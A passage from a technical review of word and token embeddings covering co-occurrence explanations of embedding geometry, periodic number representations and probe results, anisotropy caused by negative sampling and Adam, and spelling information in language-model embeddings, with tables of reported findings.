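Nava and Wyart found the predicted order in vectors computed from $M^{\star}$ and, for this tree, in the output embeddings of Gemma 2B. *Flower* and *tree* separate about as strongly as *bird* and *fish*, so real vectors can mix those two splits. The theory describes the average for each distance and treats differences between individual pairs as noise. For their tests, they left out words with more than one relevant sense and simplified WordNet so that each word had a single parent.

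Another theory, by Kiho Park and colleagues, explains the same geometry by what it lets a model do. To switch from *bird* to *fish* without affecting whether the subject is an animal, a model should represent the difference between birds and fish at right angles to the difference between animals and other things. Nava and Wyart reply that co-occurrence produces roughly this arrangement even in vectors that no model uses. The arrangement therefore doesn't require a special mechanism, though language models may still use it.

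### From word pairs to language models

Next-word prediction uses a different table, but the same regularities can appear in it. Its ideal scores are PMI plus the next word's log frequency. Adding this term shifts every current word's row equally, so it preserves parallelograms. Word order now matters, so *February* might follow *January* more often than *January* follows *February*. But if the association between two months depends only on the number of months from the first to the second, shifting every month by one still leaves the table unchanged, so its strongest patterns are still waves and the months still form a circle.

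This explains how simple models with different objectives can produce the same patterns. But a transformer's layers respond to whole contexts instead of pairs of words, and could in principle work with almost any input vectors, so a ring of months in Gemma might have another cause. Training may produce the ring because it helps the model work out, for example, which month comes five months after November. Either cause would produce a ring, so finding a ring doesn't show which is responsible.

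Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how closely processing in the layers follows co-occurrence. For each part of a model's attention layers, they calculated how much attention one token gives another on average across a body of text. They then used these fixed averages, together with the model's own input embeddings and weights, to predict the average vector of each of 1,000 common tokens at every layer. In another version, they replaced the measured attention with counts of how often the tokens occurred within five words of each other. The scores are the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors, after subtracting the overall mean:

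| Source of the attention pattern | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| None (each token processed alone) | 0.797 | 0.686 |

Co-occurrence gives fairly good predictions, but so does processing each token alone. Co-occurrence provides about a third of the improvement that measured attention brings over that baseline in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma. In Qwen-3-14B, the co-occurrence version scored only 0.258, although numerical instability accounts for much of that failure. Every version uses the trained weights, so even good scores don't show that co-occurrence alone determines the vectors.

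The link is much closer early in training. Adler and colleagues replaced the attention of three Pythia models with averages that ignore word order, for the 1,000 most common tokens. Up to about step 100 of 143,000, this made almost no difference to the loss, although the models were already learning fast. A gap between the losses with normal and averaged attention opened at around step 128 and grew sharply up to step 2,000, as the models began to use patterns specific to their input text. By the end of training, the largest model predicted real text better than the smallest, but their losses were similar with averaged attention.

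Im and colleagues likewise found that transformers start from simple word statistics and later move away from them. Co-occurrence may therefore determine how the vectors are arranged early on, with later training keeping the useful parts of that arrangement. A direct test would be to retrain a language model on text with altered seasonal associations but unchanged statements about the order of the months. If the ring of months changed along with the associations, that would be much stronger evidence for this explanation than a resemblance between two finished models.

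## What do number embeddings reveal about the roles of data, architecture and optimiser?

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on numbers by retraining a language model on altered text. They also trained PPMI, word2vec and several next-word networks on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. All the methods produced vectors with the same periodic patterns. But when they used a simple classifier to predict a number's last digit from its vector, accuracy ranged from barely above chance to 87%, and next-word models had both the lowest and the highest scores.

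### Waves across a thousand vectors

The Llama 3 tokenizer gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so each has its own vector. Suppose one entry of these vectors is high for 0, 10, 20 and so on, and low for the numbers in between. That entry repeats every ten numbers. Fourier analysis measures how closely the vectors $\mathbf{w}_n$ follow a wave that repeats every $T$ numbers:

$$\text{power}=\frac{1}{1000}\left(\Big\|\sum_{n=0}^{999}\cos\!\Big(\frac{360n}{T}°\Big)\mathbf{w}_n\Big\|^2+\Big\|\sum_{n=0}^{999}\sin\!\Big(\frac{360n}{T}°\Big)\mathbf{w}_n\Big\|^2\right)$$

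A spike is a period with much more power than the periods next to it. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of GPT-2 XL, and similar ones in other language models. In the 2026 study, every released model examined had spikes at 2, 5 and 10, including GloVe, FastText and language models that aren't transformers.

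Fu and colleagues also found these spikes without any vectors, when they replaced each number with its frequency in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. A model could therefore have the spikes just because its vectors contain some information about frequency.

### Why a spike is not enough

The second measurement is whether a linear probe can predict the remainder when a number is divided by $T$. For $T=10$, the remainder is the last digit. The probe trains on nine-tenths of the numbers and has to classify the rest. The score is

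$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

A strong spike doesn't guarantee a good score. In an example from the paper, the numbers 0 to 24 each have a vector with a single entry:

$$w_n=5\,(n\bmod 5)+B\,\lfloor n/5\rfloor$$

The first part depends on the number's remainder after division by 5, and the second on how many whole fives it contains. For 12, the entry is 10 + 2*B*.

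| Remainder | Entries when *B* = 0.2 | Entries when *B* = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 11, 22, 33, 44 |
| 1 | 5, 5.2, 5.4, 5.6, 5.8 | 5, 16, 27, 38, 49 |
| 2 | 10, 10.2, 10.4, 10.6, 10.8 | 10, 21, 32, 43, 54 |
| 3 | 15, 15.2, 15.4, 15.6, 15.8 | 15, 26, 37, 48, 59 |
| 4 | 20, 20.2, 20.4, 20.6, 20.8 | 20, 31, 42, 53, 64 |

In both columns, each row's average is 5 more than the previous row's, so the pattern that repeats every five numbers is equally strong. When *B* is 0.2, each remainder has its own stretch of the number line, and a linear probe identifies every remainder correctly. When *B* is 11, the stretches overlap. Because each embedding has only one entry, a linear probe can at best cut the line into five pieces and assign a remainder to each. It gets at most 9 of the 25 numbers right, or 36%, compared with 20% for guessing.

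If the two parts were in separate entries, the probe could use only the first. The spike is misleading only when numbers with the same remainder also differ a lot along the directions that contain the periodic pattern.

This happened in an LSTM. Its vectors had about ten times as much power as a transformer's in patterns that repeat every ten numbers, but a probe could hardly read the last digit from them. In the direction that best separated the last digits, the variance between last-digit groups was 23 times the variance within them for the transformer, and 0.29 times for the LSTM.

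### Scores on the same text

The networks in the main comparison have 230 to 320 million parameters. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent networks that update a running summary of the input by a linear rule. AdamW and Muon are optimisers, which turn gradients into changes to a model's weights.

| Vectors | Optimiser | Even or odd | Remainder after dividing by 5 | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
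| PPMI | – | 54.4 | 20.8 | 27.1 |
| Word2vec | – | 40.7 | 25.0 | 29.3 |
| LSTM | AdamW | 9.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Transformer | AdamW | 89.1 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Transformer | Muon | 96.1 | 63.5 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | AdamW | 91.1 | 46.4 | 69.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Muon | 95.1 | 55.2 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | AdamW | 95.0 | 55.3 | 80.1 |
| Mamba-2 | Muon | 93.8 | 50.7 | 76.7 |

PPMI and word2vec do about equally well on last digits, as expected from two methods that fit nearly the same table. Their vectors contain some information about the last digit, but much less than those of most of the networks. Two kinds of nonlinear probe gave similar results. The best last-digit score across all probes was 29.3 for PPMI, 32.4 for word2vec and 2.7 for the LSTM, so the PPMI and word2vec vectors don't seem to contain much information about the digit that a linear probe would miss.

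The scores for dividing by 5 understate what the vectors contain. The probe for last digits was right 87% of the time on the Muon transformer's vectors, which gives a score of 85.4. The last digit determines the remainder after dividing by 5, but the probe trained to predict that remainder directly was right only 71% of the time. It has to put numbers ending in 3 and 8 in the same group, which is hard for a linear probe if their vectors are far apart.

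No method scored above chance for remainders after dividing by 3, 7 or 9, which the last digit doesn't reveal.

### Changing the text

Fu and colleagues then retrained the Muon transformer with different kinds of information removed:

| Change | Even or odd | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| None (context of 1,024 tokens) | 96.1 | 85.4 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 93.5 | 72.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 88.7 | 51.7 |
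| Context of 4 tokens | 87.3 | 47.4 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 71.7 | 40.6 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 94.1 | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 89.6 | 53.0 |
| One number per segment | 85.9 | 45.0 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 70.7 | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn by frequency | −5.9 | 1.2 |

The most drastic change was to replace every number in the text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs overall. The surrounding words then carry no information about the number, and the probe did no better than chance. But the spikes at 2, 5 and 10 were almost unchanged, so the model can learn them from the frequencies of the numbers alone.

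One likely reason is that all the networks use weight tying, so their input vectors are also output vectors, which often have to reflect word frequency.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the distances between number embeddings are more similar across language models than the distances between embeddings of random tokens. The number embeddings also have the same dominant periods across models, but these could simply come from the frequencies of numbers in text. The similar distances are better evidence that the models learned the same things about numbers, although frequency could contribute to them too.

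The swapped version kept each text's words in place but replaced its numbers with numbers from elsewhere in the corpus, in their original order. A number could still occur near the numbers it normally accompanies, but no longer near its original words. The last-digit score fell to 28.8. Numbers alone still provide some information, but their link to words matters a great deal, perhaps because *1995* and *$19.95* occur in different kinds of sentence.

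The one-number version tested the opposite case. It left the text intact but split it into segments with one number each, and the model could use only the current segment. The score of 45.0 shows how much the model can learn from the words around each number without seeing other numbers. Allowing up to eight numbers per segment brought the score most of the way back to the original.

Shortening the context also lowered the score, but the two effects are hard to separate, because a short context usually contains fewer numbers and the segments are short wherever numbers are close together. A context of two tokens also halves the number of predictions the model learns from, because the first token of each pair has nothing before it.

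Still, increasing the context from 2 tokens to 1,024 more than doubled the last-digit score. The embeddings of a model that only predicts the next token can therefore gain a lot from a long context, which limits how far the earlier comparison between next-word prediction and skip-gram with a window of one holds.

### Why did the LSTM fail?

The LSTM and the AdamW transformer had the same objective, text, tokenizer, optimiser and vector length, and both used weight tying. On last digits, the LSTM scored 2.0 and the transformer scored 72.1. The architecture can therefore determine whether next-word training produces this structure.

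Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to four made no difference, so depth alone doesn't explain the failure. A more likely cause, according to a later version of the paper, is that the LSTM lacked residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Adding them to the 12-layer LSTM raised its score from 2 to 39 on last digits and from 9 to 85 on telling even numbers from odd ones.

Transformers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 all have residual connections, which give the input vectors a direct path to the prediction. Without that path, every error signal must pass back through all the layers to reach an input vector. The LSTM's tied vectors also get a direct signal because they serve as output vectors, but that signal seems to have added little information about numbers beyond frequency.

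It's also possible that the original LSTM trained badly, since deep recurrent networks without residual connections are difficult to train. In that case, its low score would reflect a poor language model more than a different way of representing numbers. Comparing how well the LSTMs predict text would help tell these explanations apart.

### The optimiser changes the ranking

AdamW scales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon works on a whole matrix at once and makes the step about equally strong in different directions.

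Mamba-2 had the best last-digit score with AdamW, eight points above the transformer, but with Muon the transformer was nine points ahead. Anyone who tested only one optimiser would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which architecture represents numbers best. Switching the transformer from Muon to AdamW lowered its score by 13 points, as much as cutting the context from 1,024 tokens to 64 did.

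In the Muon runs, Muon trained the matrices inside the layers, while AdamW trained the embeddings with the same learning rate as in the AdamW runs. Muon must therefore have affected the embeddings through the layers, since the gradients of both input and output vectors depend on those layers.

These gaps might shrink with more training. Probe scores rose smoothly throughout, and released language models from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) score almost 100 on last digits. The optimisers may therefore differ in how fast their scores rise rather than in their final scores. Some larger models also encode remainders that the smaller ones don't. Llama 3 8B scores 99.8 on remainders after division by 3, and DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.4 on remainders after division by 7.

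### How much comes from predicting the next word?

The transformer scores 72.1 and 85.4 against word2vec's 29.3, but next-word prediction alone may not explain the gap, because word2vec also has a different context, no layers and a different training procedure. The four networks' vectors have 1,024 entries each, but the paper's table of training settings omits word2vec and PPMI. Window size and vector length made a big difference in earlier comparisons, so word2vec might score higher with better tuning.

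The fairest comparison is probably between word2vec and the transformer with a two-token context, because that transformer, like skip-gram, learns only from pairs of words. It scored 40.6, 11 points more than word2vec. Fu and colleagues point instead to the one-number transformer, which scored 45.0, and suggest that next-word prediction extracts more from the text around a number than the classical methods do.

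Both of these transformers used Muon, though, and on the full text, using Muon instead of AdamW raised the score by 13 points, about as much as their leads over word2vec. They also still had 12 layers. Training a next-word model with no layers on the same text would show how much the objective contributes by itself.

PPMI, which counts co-occurrences and involves no prediction, scored 25 points higher than the LSTM. Next-word prediction therefore does not always encode more about numbers than counting does.

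### Learning from addition alone

Next-word training can also produce these patterns from text that contains no words. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums, with the loss covering just the answer. In one experiment, the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three. For 123,456,789 + 111,222,333, the last groups add up to 1,122, so the model has to write 122 and carry 1. In general, if $a$ and $b$ are two matching groups and $\gamma$ is the carry from the previous group, the answer is

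$$c=(a+b+\gamma)\bmod 1000$$

The model has to work out a remainder for every group. Its embeddings scored 100 on last digits with both optimisers. Because of weight tying, the model also uses these embeddings to score possible answers, so training directly pushes them to represent remainders.

In the other experiment, all numbers and answers were below 1,000, so each was a single token and no remainder was needed. The last-digit scores stayed around zero, and the spikes varied with the optimiser and the random starting values. Yet one of these models eventually learned to solve sums it hadn't seen in training. A model can therefore learn to add even if a linear probe can't read the last digit from its embeddings.

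The two experiments had the same objective and architecture, so the difference came from the sums and how the tokenizer split them. The number base matters too. In base 15, the model learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, instead of the 2, 5 and 10 it learned in base 10. In base 16, it learned no remainders, not even whether a number was odd. According to the paper, the model can split the task into two smaller ones in bases 10 and 15 because each is a product of two different primes, whereas 16 is a power of 2. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the last digit in base 16 still determines whether a number is even.

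### What pretrained embeddings do for addition

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add two numbers of up to 260 and studied how it does so. It got 99.7% of new sums right. To add 15 and 93, the model scores the possible answers by adding together waves of different periods. A wave with a period of 2 raises the scores of even numbers, and one with a period of 10 raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. Much longer waves raise the scores of numbers of about the right size, so 108 gets the highest total.

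To test whether the model depends on these waves, the researchers removed either the long or the short periods (with the boundary at about ten) from the outputs of its layers:

| Periods removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while the attention layers contribute most to getting the last digit right. The model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 without the long periods in the MLP layers, and errors smaller than 6 without the short periods in the attention layers.

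GPT-2 XL reached only 94.4% when it learned the task from random starting weights. Its embeddings had no spikes at short periods, and it was often off by one. This fits the later finding that adding single-token numbers doesn't reliably teach a model about remainders.

The smaller GPT-2 benefited even more from pretrained embeddings. It got 54% of sums right when all its weights started out random, and 100% in all five runs when it had frozen pretrained embeddings and only the other weights started out random. Bochkov's experiments showed that layers can learn to use input vectors with no meaning, but those models trained on billions of tokens. This model had only about 54,000 training sums, so good embeddings made a much bigger difference.

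Zhou and colleagues credit the periodic patterns for this improvement, but the experiment also transferred the embeddings' information about size and order. It can't distinguish the effect of the spikes from that of the well-separated groups either, because GPT-2's embeddings have both.

One model was trained on text whose numbers had been redrawn by frequency, which preserves the spikes but destroys the groups. When the researchers fine-tuned this model and the original on six- and nine-digit addition, the original learned much faster. The spikes alone were evidently not enough to match it, but this is only a partial test of whether the groups help, because the original could also have benefited from what its layers had learned about numbers.

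## What besides meaning ends up in the vectors?

Fu and colleagues found that number embeddings reflect how often each number occurs. The embeddings of ordinary words also reflect frequency. They often share a large component with all the other vectors, and in language models they contain a good deal of information about spelling. Cosine similarity reflects all of these properties as well as meaning, so they affect many of the scores in earlier sections.

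### Word frequency

In a table of raw counts, frequency determines a vector's length. If one word is ten times as common as another but has the same mix of neighbours, its row is ten times as long and points the same way. PMI removes the difference in length, because the word's total and its count with each neighbour both rise tenfold. But rare words still stand out in a PPMI table, because their rows have few entries above zero and those entries are usually large.

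Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, compared how word frequency affects GloVe and skip-gram vectors. They trained both methods on text8, a small Wikipedia sample, with 50 entries per vector, and sorted the words into four frequency bands. They then averaged the vectors of 400 words, 100 from each band, and took each vector's dot product with that average.

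In GloVe, a vector's direction clearly depended on word frequency, and the vectors of rare words pointed away from the average vector. This supports the earlier suspicion that GloVe's biases don't absorb all the frequency information. In skip-gram, dot products with the average vector were similar in every frequency band, only slightly lower for rare words. After Mimno and Thompson scaled all the skip-gram vectors to the same length, the rarest and most common words were closest to the average direction. Together, the two skip-gram results suggest that words of moderate frequency have the longest vectors.

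Language models can show a similar rise and fall. Lopardo and colleagues plotted vector length against the logarithm of token frequency in tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the untied model's input matrix, nearly all lengths were between 0.8 and 1.0 because the vectors had barely moved from their starting values. In its output matrix and the tied model's shared matrix, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then decreased for the most common tokens.

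### Vectors in a narrow cone

A set of vectors is anisotropic if they mostly point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly around the origin. The simplest cause is a component that all the vectors share. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part of length 2 and an individual part of length 1, and the shared part and all the individual parts are at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two words is then 4/5, or 0.8, even if the words have nothing in common. Subtracting the average vector from every vector lowers the cosine to about zero.

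Mimno and Thompson found that skip-gram's word vectors and context vectors form two cones pointing in opposite directions. All the word vectors they sampled had a large positive dot product with the average word vector, and almost every dot product between a word vector and a context vector was negative. In GloVe, the word and context vectors were instead roughly noisy copies of each other.

They attribute the split to negative sampling. At the start of training, all dot products are close to zero, so the model gives every pair a probability of 0.5 of being real. For each real pair, the real neighbour pulls with a weight of 0.5, while five random words push with a total weight of 2.5. Training therefore begins by driving the word and context vectors apart. As the dot products become negative, the pushes weaken and the pull strengthens. For *Tuesday*, the pull settled at 0.693 and each push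 at 0.138, so the five pushes almost balanced the pull. For *the*, the five pushes totalled 0.91, still more than the pull of 0.58.

To test this, Mimno and Thompson varied the number of random words from 1 to 15, with ten runs at each setting. More random words made the vectors point more strongly in the shared direction, and the random starting values made no visible difference. The number of entries per vector had a much smaller effect.

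The PMI formula leads to the same prediction. The ideal dot product is PMI minus ln *k*, and ln *k* is the same for every pair. The vectors can subtract this constant with a single direction. For *k* = 5, every word vector can have the entry 1.27 in that direction and every context vector −1.27, which adds −1.61, or −ln 5, to every dot product. GloVe's biases can absorb a constant like this, so its vectors don't need such a direction.

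The cone does little harm to skip-gram's scores. Subtracting the average vector lowered the correlation with SimLex-999 from 0.283 to 0.271 and raised the correlation with MEN from 0.556 to 0.575.

### Why language models develop a cone

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, found that the word vectors in an English-to-German translation transformer lay in a cone, with a positive cosine between almost every pair. The model used the same matrix for input and output.

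In their explanation, training pushes a rare word's output vector away from nearly every final vector $\mathbf{h}$ the network produces, because the word is almost never the correct next word.

The extreme case is a word that is in the vocabulary but never appears in the text. If all the final vectors lie on one side of some plane through the origin, there is a direction that has a negative dot product with every one of them. Gao and colleagues prove that moving the unseen word's vector in such a direction keeps lowering the loss, however far it goes. They also argue that layer normalisation, which rescales the final vectors, makes this condition very likely. Rare words behave much like unseen ones, so their vectors all drift the same way.

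Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that this account is incomplete. In plain gradient descent, the pull on the correct word's vector balances the pushes on all the others, so the average output vector never moves and the vectors can't shift as a group.

They trace the shift to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of recent squared gradients. For a token's output vector, this average turned out to be roughly proportional to the token's frequency. For the same gradient, the vector of a token 100 times rarer therefore moves about ten times as far.

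In the earlier example, the pull on *coffee* had a weight of 0.33, and the pushes on *tea* and *gravel* had weights of 0.24 and 0.09, so the pushes cancelled the pull. Suppose *gravel* is 100 times rarer than the other two words, so that Adam makes its step ten times as large. The total becomes 0.33 − 0.24 − 0.90 = −0.81, and the average vector moves away from $\mathbf{h}$.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this with Coupled Adam, a version of Adam that uses the same running average for every token's embedding. They trained small GPT-2-style models that differed only in the optimiser for the embeddings. These are the results for models with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens:

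| Optimiser for the embeddings | Length of the average vector, relative to a typical vector | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation between length and frequency | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.82 | 0.05 | −0.66 | 3.03 |
| Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 2.97 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 3.00 |

If all the vectors were equally long, a relative length of 0.82 would mean an average cosine of about 0.67 between words. The shared direction almost disappears without Adam's separate scaling for each token, which is strong evidence that Adam causes most of the shift in these models.

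With standard Adam, common tokens tend to have shorter vectors. This is compatible with the rising part of Lopardo and colleagues' plots because the correlation in the table uses frequency itself rather than its logarithm. A few extremely common tokens therefore dominate the correlation, and those are the tokens whose vectors got shorter in the plots.

The human ratings score in the table measures how well the model's cosines match human judgements, averaged over SimLex-999, MEN, WordSim-353 and Rare Words. With standard Adam, this score fell from 0.15 to 0.05 as the training text grew from 5 to 20 billion tokens, even though the test loss improved from 3.14 to 3.03.

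The difference is smaller in larger models. For models with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, the correlation with human ratings was 0.54 with Adam and 0.67 with Coupled Adam, and the test losses were almost equal. With a quarter of the text, Coupled Adam had a slightly higher loss. But Gao and colleagues improved both language modelling and translation by penalising high cosine similarity between word vectors, so the cone may do some harm in smaller models.

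### Do these explanations compete?

The two explanations for language models complement each other. Gao and colleagues explain which way rare words move, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk explain why they move far enough to shift the average. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021), freezing only the rare tokens' embeddings during training reduced the problem for all tokens, which supports both explanations.

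Mimno and Thompson's explanation applies to a different objective, negative sampling, and doesn't depend on Adam. Nothing in negative sampling makes the pulls and pushes cancel out, so even plain gradient descent can shift the average vector.

The papers disagree about how word2vec vectors are distributed. Gao and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions and saw them spread widely around the origin. The plot is weaker evidence than Mimno and Thompson's dot products, and the two teams may have used different word2vec settings.

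Both explanations for language models concern output vectors, so input vectors in a separate matrix should form much less of a cone. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports an average cosine between input embeddings of 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3 and 0.02 in Qwen3-32B, which have separate matrices. In three models with tied matrices, the average is 0.06 (Gemma 3 1B), 0.13 (Llama 3.2 1B) and 0.45 (SmolLM2-135M). This fits the prediction, but the tied models are also far smaller, and their averages vary widely.

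GPT-OSS-120B probably has longer vectors than the other models rather than more anisotropic ones. The paper describes it as by far the most anisotropic because its average vector has a length of 22, compared with 0.2 to 2.2 in the others, but its average cosine is only 0.05.

### How a shared direction distorts nearest neighbours

A shared direction can change the order of a word's neighbours when the relative lengths of the vectors' shared and individual parts depend on word frequency. If each part had the same length for every word, the order would stay the same. Suppose the shared part has length 1 for all words, while the individual part has length 0.5 for rare words, since the model has learned little about them, and length 2 for common words.

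| Pair | Cosine | Cosine without the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated rare words | 0.80 | 0 |
| Two related common words | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| A rare word and an unrelated common word | 0.40 | 0 |

The two unrelated rare words have more similar vectors than the two related common ones, and a rare word's nearest neighbours are mostly other rare words. This could partly explain the finding by Faruqui and colleagues that words tend to have neighbours of similar frequency.

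Subtracting the average vector before calculating cosines removes much of this distortion. *Kronecker Embeddings* describes a stronger remedy by Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath that also removes the few strongest patterns, because they mostly represent frequency. Discarding the strongest SVD patterns may have helped Sahlgren and Lenci for the same reason.

### What embeddings contain about spelling

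A language model receives each token as an arbitrary number, so it can't see that *coffee* contains an *f*. Its embeddings contain a lot of information about letters anyway. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a small nonlinear probe for each letter to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. Half the test tokens contained the letter, and forms of the same word, such as *run* and *running*, could not appear in both the training and test sets. In the scores below, 100 is perfect and guessing gets about 50:

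| Embeddings | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Next word | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa | Missing words | 86.4 |
| GPT-2 | Next word | 84.3 |
| BERT (with capitals) | Missing words | 78.5 |
| GloVe, 300 entries | Co-occurrence counts | 67.6 |
| Random vectors | None | About 50 |

GPT-2 predicts the next word and RoBERTa predicts missing words, but they split text into tokens in the same way and score about the same, so this difference in objective seems to matter little. BERT also predicts missing words but uses a different tokenizer, and it scores 8 points lower.

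Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, set a harder task by training a probe, a small transformer, to write out a token's whole spelling from its embedding. The probe spelled 33% of unseen tokens correctly for GPT-2 and 32% for RoBERTa-Large, but none with random vectors. Some of this success came from similar tokens in the training set, since a probe that has seen *dog* can guess *dogs*. Removing such tokens from the training set cut the scores to 17% and 18%.

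With similar words removed, the probe correctly spelled 10% of whole words from the vectors of the smaller RoBERTa-Base and 1.6% from GloVe's. It spelled only 13% correctly for CharacterBERT, which computes its word vectors from letters, so the probe's failure to spell a word doesn't show that the vector lacks information about its spelling.

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a linear probe couldn't identify the letter at a given position in a token, and concludes that embeddings don't encode their tokens' characters. But Kaushal and Mahowald, and also Itzhak and Levy, used nonlinear probes. Embeddings therefore seem to contain clues to spelling that take more than a linear probe to extract.

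### Where the spelling comes from

Kaushal and Mahowald considered several explanations for how a model learns which letters a token contains. The GPT-J probe detected a letter almost as well in second position (94.5%) as in first (95.2%), which suggests that the model doesn't rely on alphabetical lists, since those would mainly teach first letters. Letters were also no easier to detect in common tokens than in rare ones, though they should be if the model learned them from seeing common words spelled out.

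Grammar explains part of the result. Only about 12% of English words contain a *y*, but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe that can recognise adverbs can often predict whether a word contains the letter. A probe given only grammatical features did much better than chance, but not well enough to explain everything the embeddings contain. Much of GloVe's score may come from grammar.

The tokenizer is the other likely source of information about letters. Suppose it treats *coffee* as one token but splits *Coffee* into *C* and *offee*. Both versions occur in similar contexts, so learning how the pieces relate to the whole word helps the model. Kaushal and Mahowald found in a small experiment that how much tokenization varied affected how much simple fixed embeddings encoded about letters. Some of the gap between GloVe and the language models may therefore come from how they split text rather than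 from their training objectives.

It is less clear whether a model benefits from more spelling information than it learns by itself. Itzhak and Levy trained embeddings to spell, used them as RoBERTa-Large's starting values, and found almost no difference in loss after 1,000 training steps. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding spelling information to embeddings lowered the loss about as much as 8% more computation would. The results may differ because Itzhak and Levy put the spelling information only in the starting values, which training could overwrite.

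*Kronecker Embeddings* replaces the input table with fixed codes for each token's characters and their positions, followed by one trained matrix. In three runs of a 124-million-parameter model, this lowered the loss by 2.5%. However, the standard model used the same matrix for input and output and the new one didn't, so that difference could account for part of the gain.

### Capitals, spaces and punctuation

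A language model's vocabulary often has separate tokens for *run*, *Run* and *run* with a space in front. *Kronecker Embeddings* examined the input embeddings of six recent models and found that these typographic variants are usually each other's nearest neighbours. In DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest neighbours of *run* were all typographic variants of it; *runs*, *running* and *runner* were not among them.

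Across all 20 test words, typographic variants made up about 46% of the top five neighbours. The figure was 68% for the ten words in the *run* and *-tion* groups, where split words distorted the results less. The sample is small, but all six models showed the pattern.

These variants probably cluster because they mean the same thing and appear in similar contexts, as the distributional hypothesis would suggest, and spelling probably has little to do with it. To a computer, *run* and *RUN* have no characters in common, yet their embeddings have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Classic word vectors often have only one entry for all these forms, so the finding doesn't show that next-word prediction encodes typography more strongly than counting does.

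The variants may also just push other relatives further down the list. In a small model trained for the same paper, 28% of the top ten neighbours were other members of the word's family, such as *runner* for *run*.

### Properties that cosine similarity misses

Information can be easy to read from a vector even if it hardly affects cosine similarity. *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* shows this with artificial nouns and adjectives that are each masculine or feminine but also differ in other ways. A linear classifier trained on the nouns correctly identified every adjective's gender, whether the vectors came from PPMI or any of five prediction methods. But a word's nearest neighbour had the wrong gender 29% of the time with PPMI and 25% with a log-bilinear model. Gender occupies only a few of the many directions in the vector space, so the words' other properties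 can outweigh it.

The same paper tested this on real text by predicting the types of people, places and things, such as *politician* or *author*, from their embeddings. One method copied the types of the nearest entity whose types were already known. The other trained a small neural network to predict the types using whichever directions in the embeddings helped.

| Vectors | Nearest entity | Trained classifier |
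|---|---|---|
| PPMI with SVD | 44.0 | 61.6 |
| Log-bilinear model | 51.7 | 63.5 |
| CBOW | 53.5 | 63.0 |
| CWindow | 53.0 | 66.1 |
| Skip-gram | 57.1 | 64.5 |
| Structured skip-gram | 52.8 | 66.2 |

Skip-gram scores highest on the nearest-neighbour test, while structured skip-gram and CWindow score highest with the classifier. PPMI trails skip-gram by 13 points on the nearest-neighbour test but by only 3 with the classifier, so most of its apparent disadvantage comes from how cosine similarity weights the information in the vectors.

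Sometimes a classifier can't find the information either. In another test with artificial words, some words had two senses, and a linear classifier had to detect the less common one. The classifier failed every time on PPMI rows when that sense made up about 35% or less of a word's uses, but on skip-gram vectors it was still almost always right at 25%.
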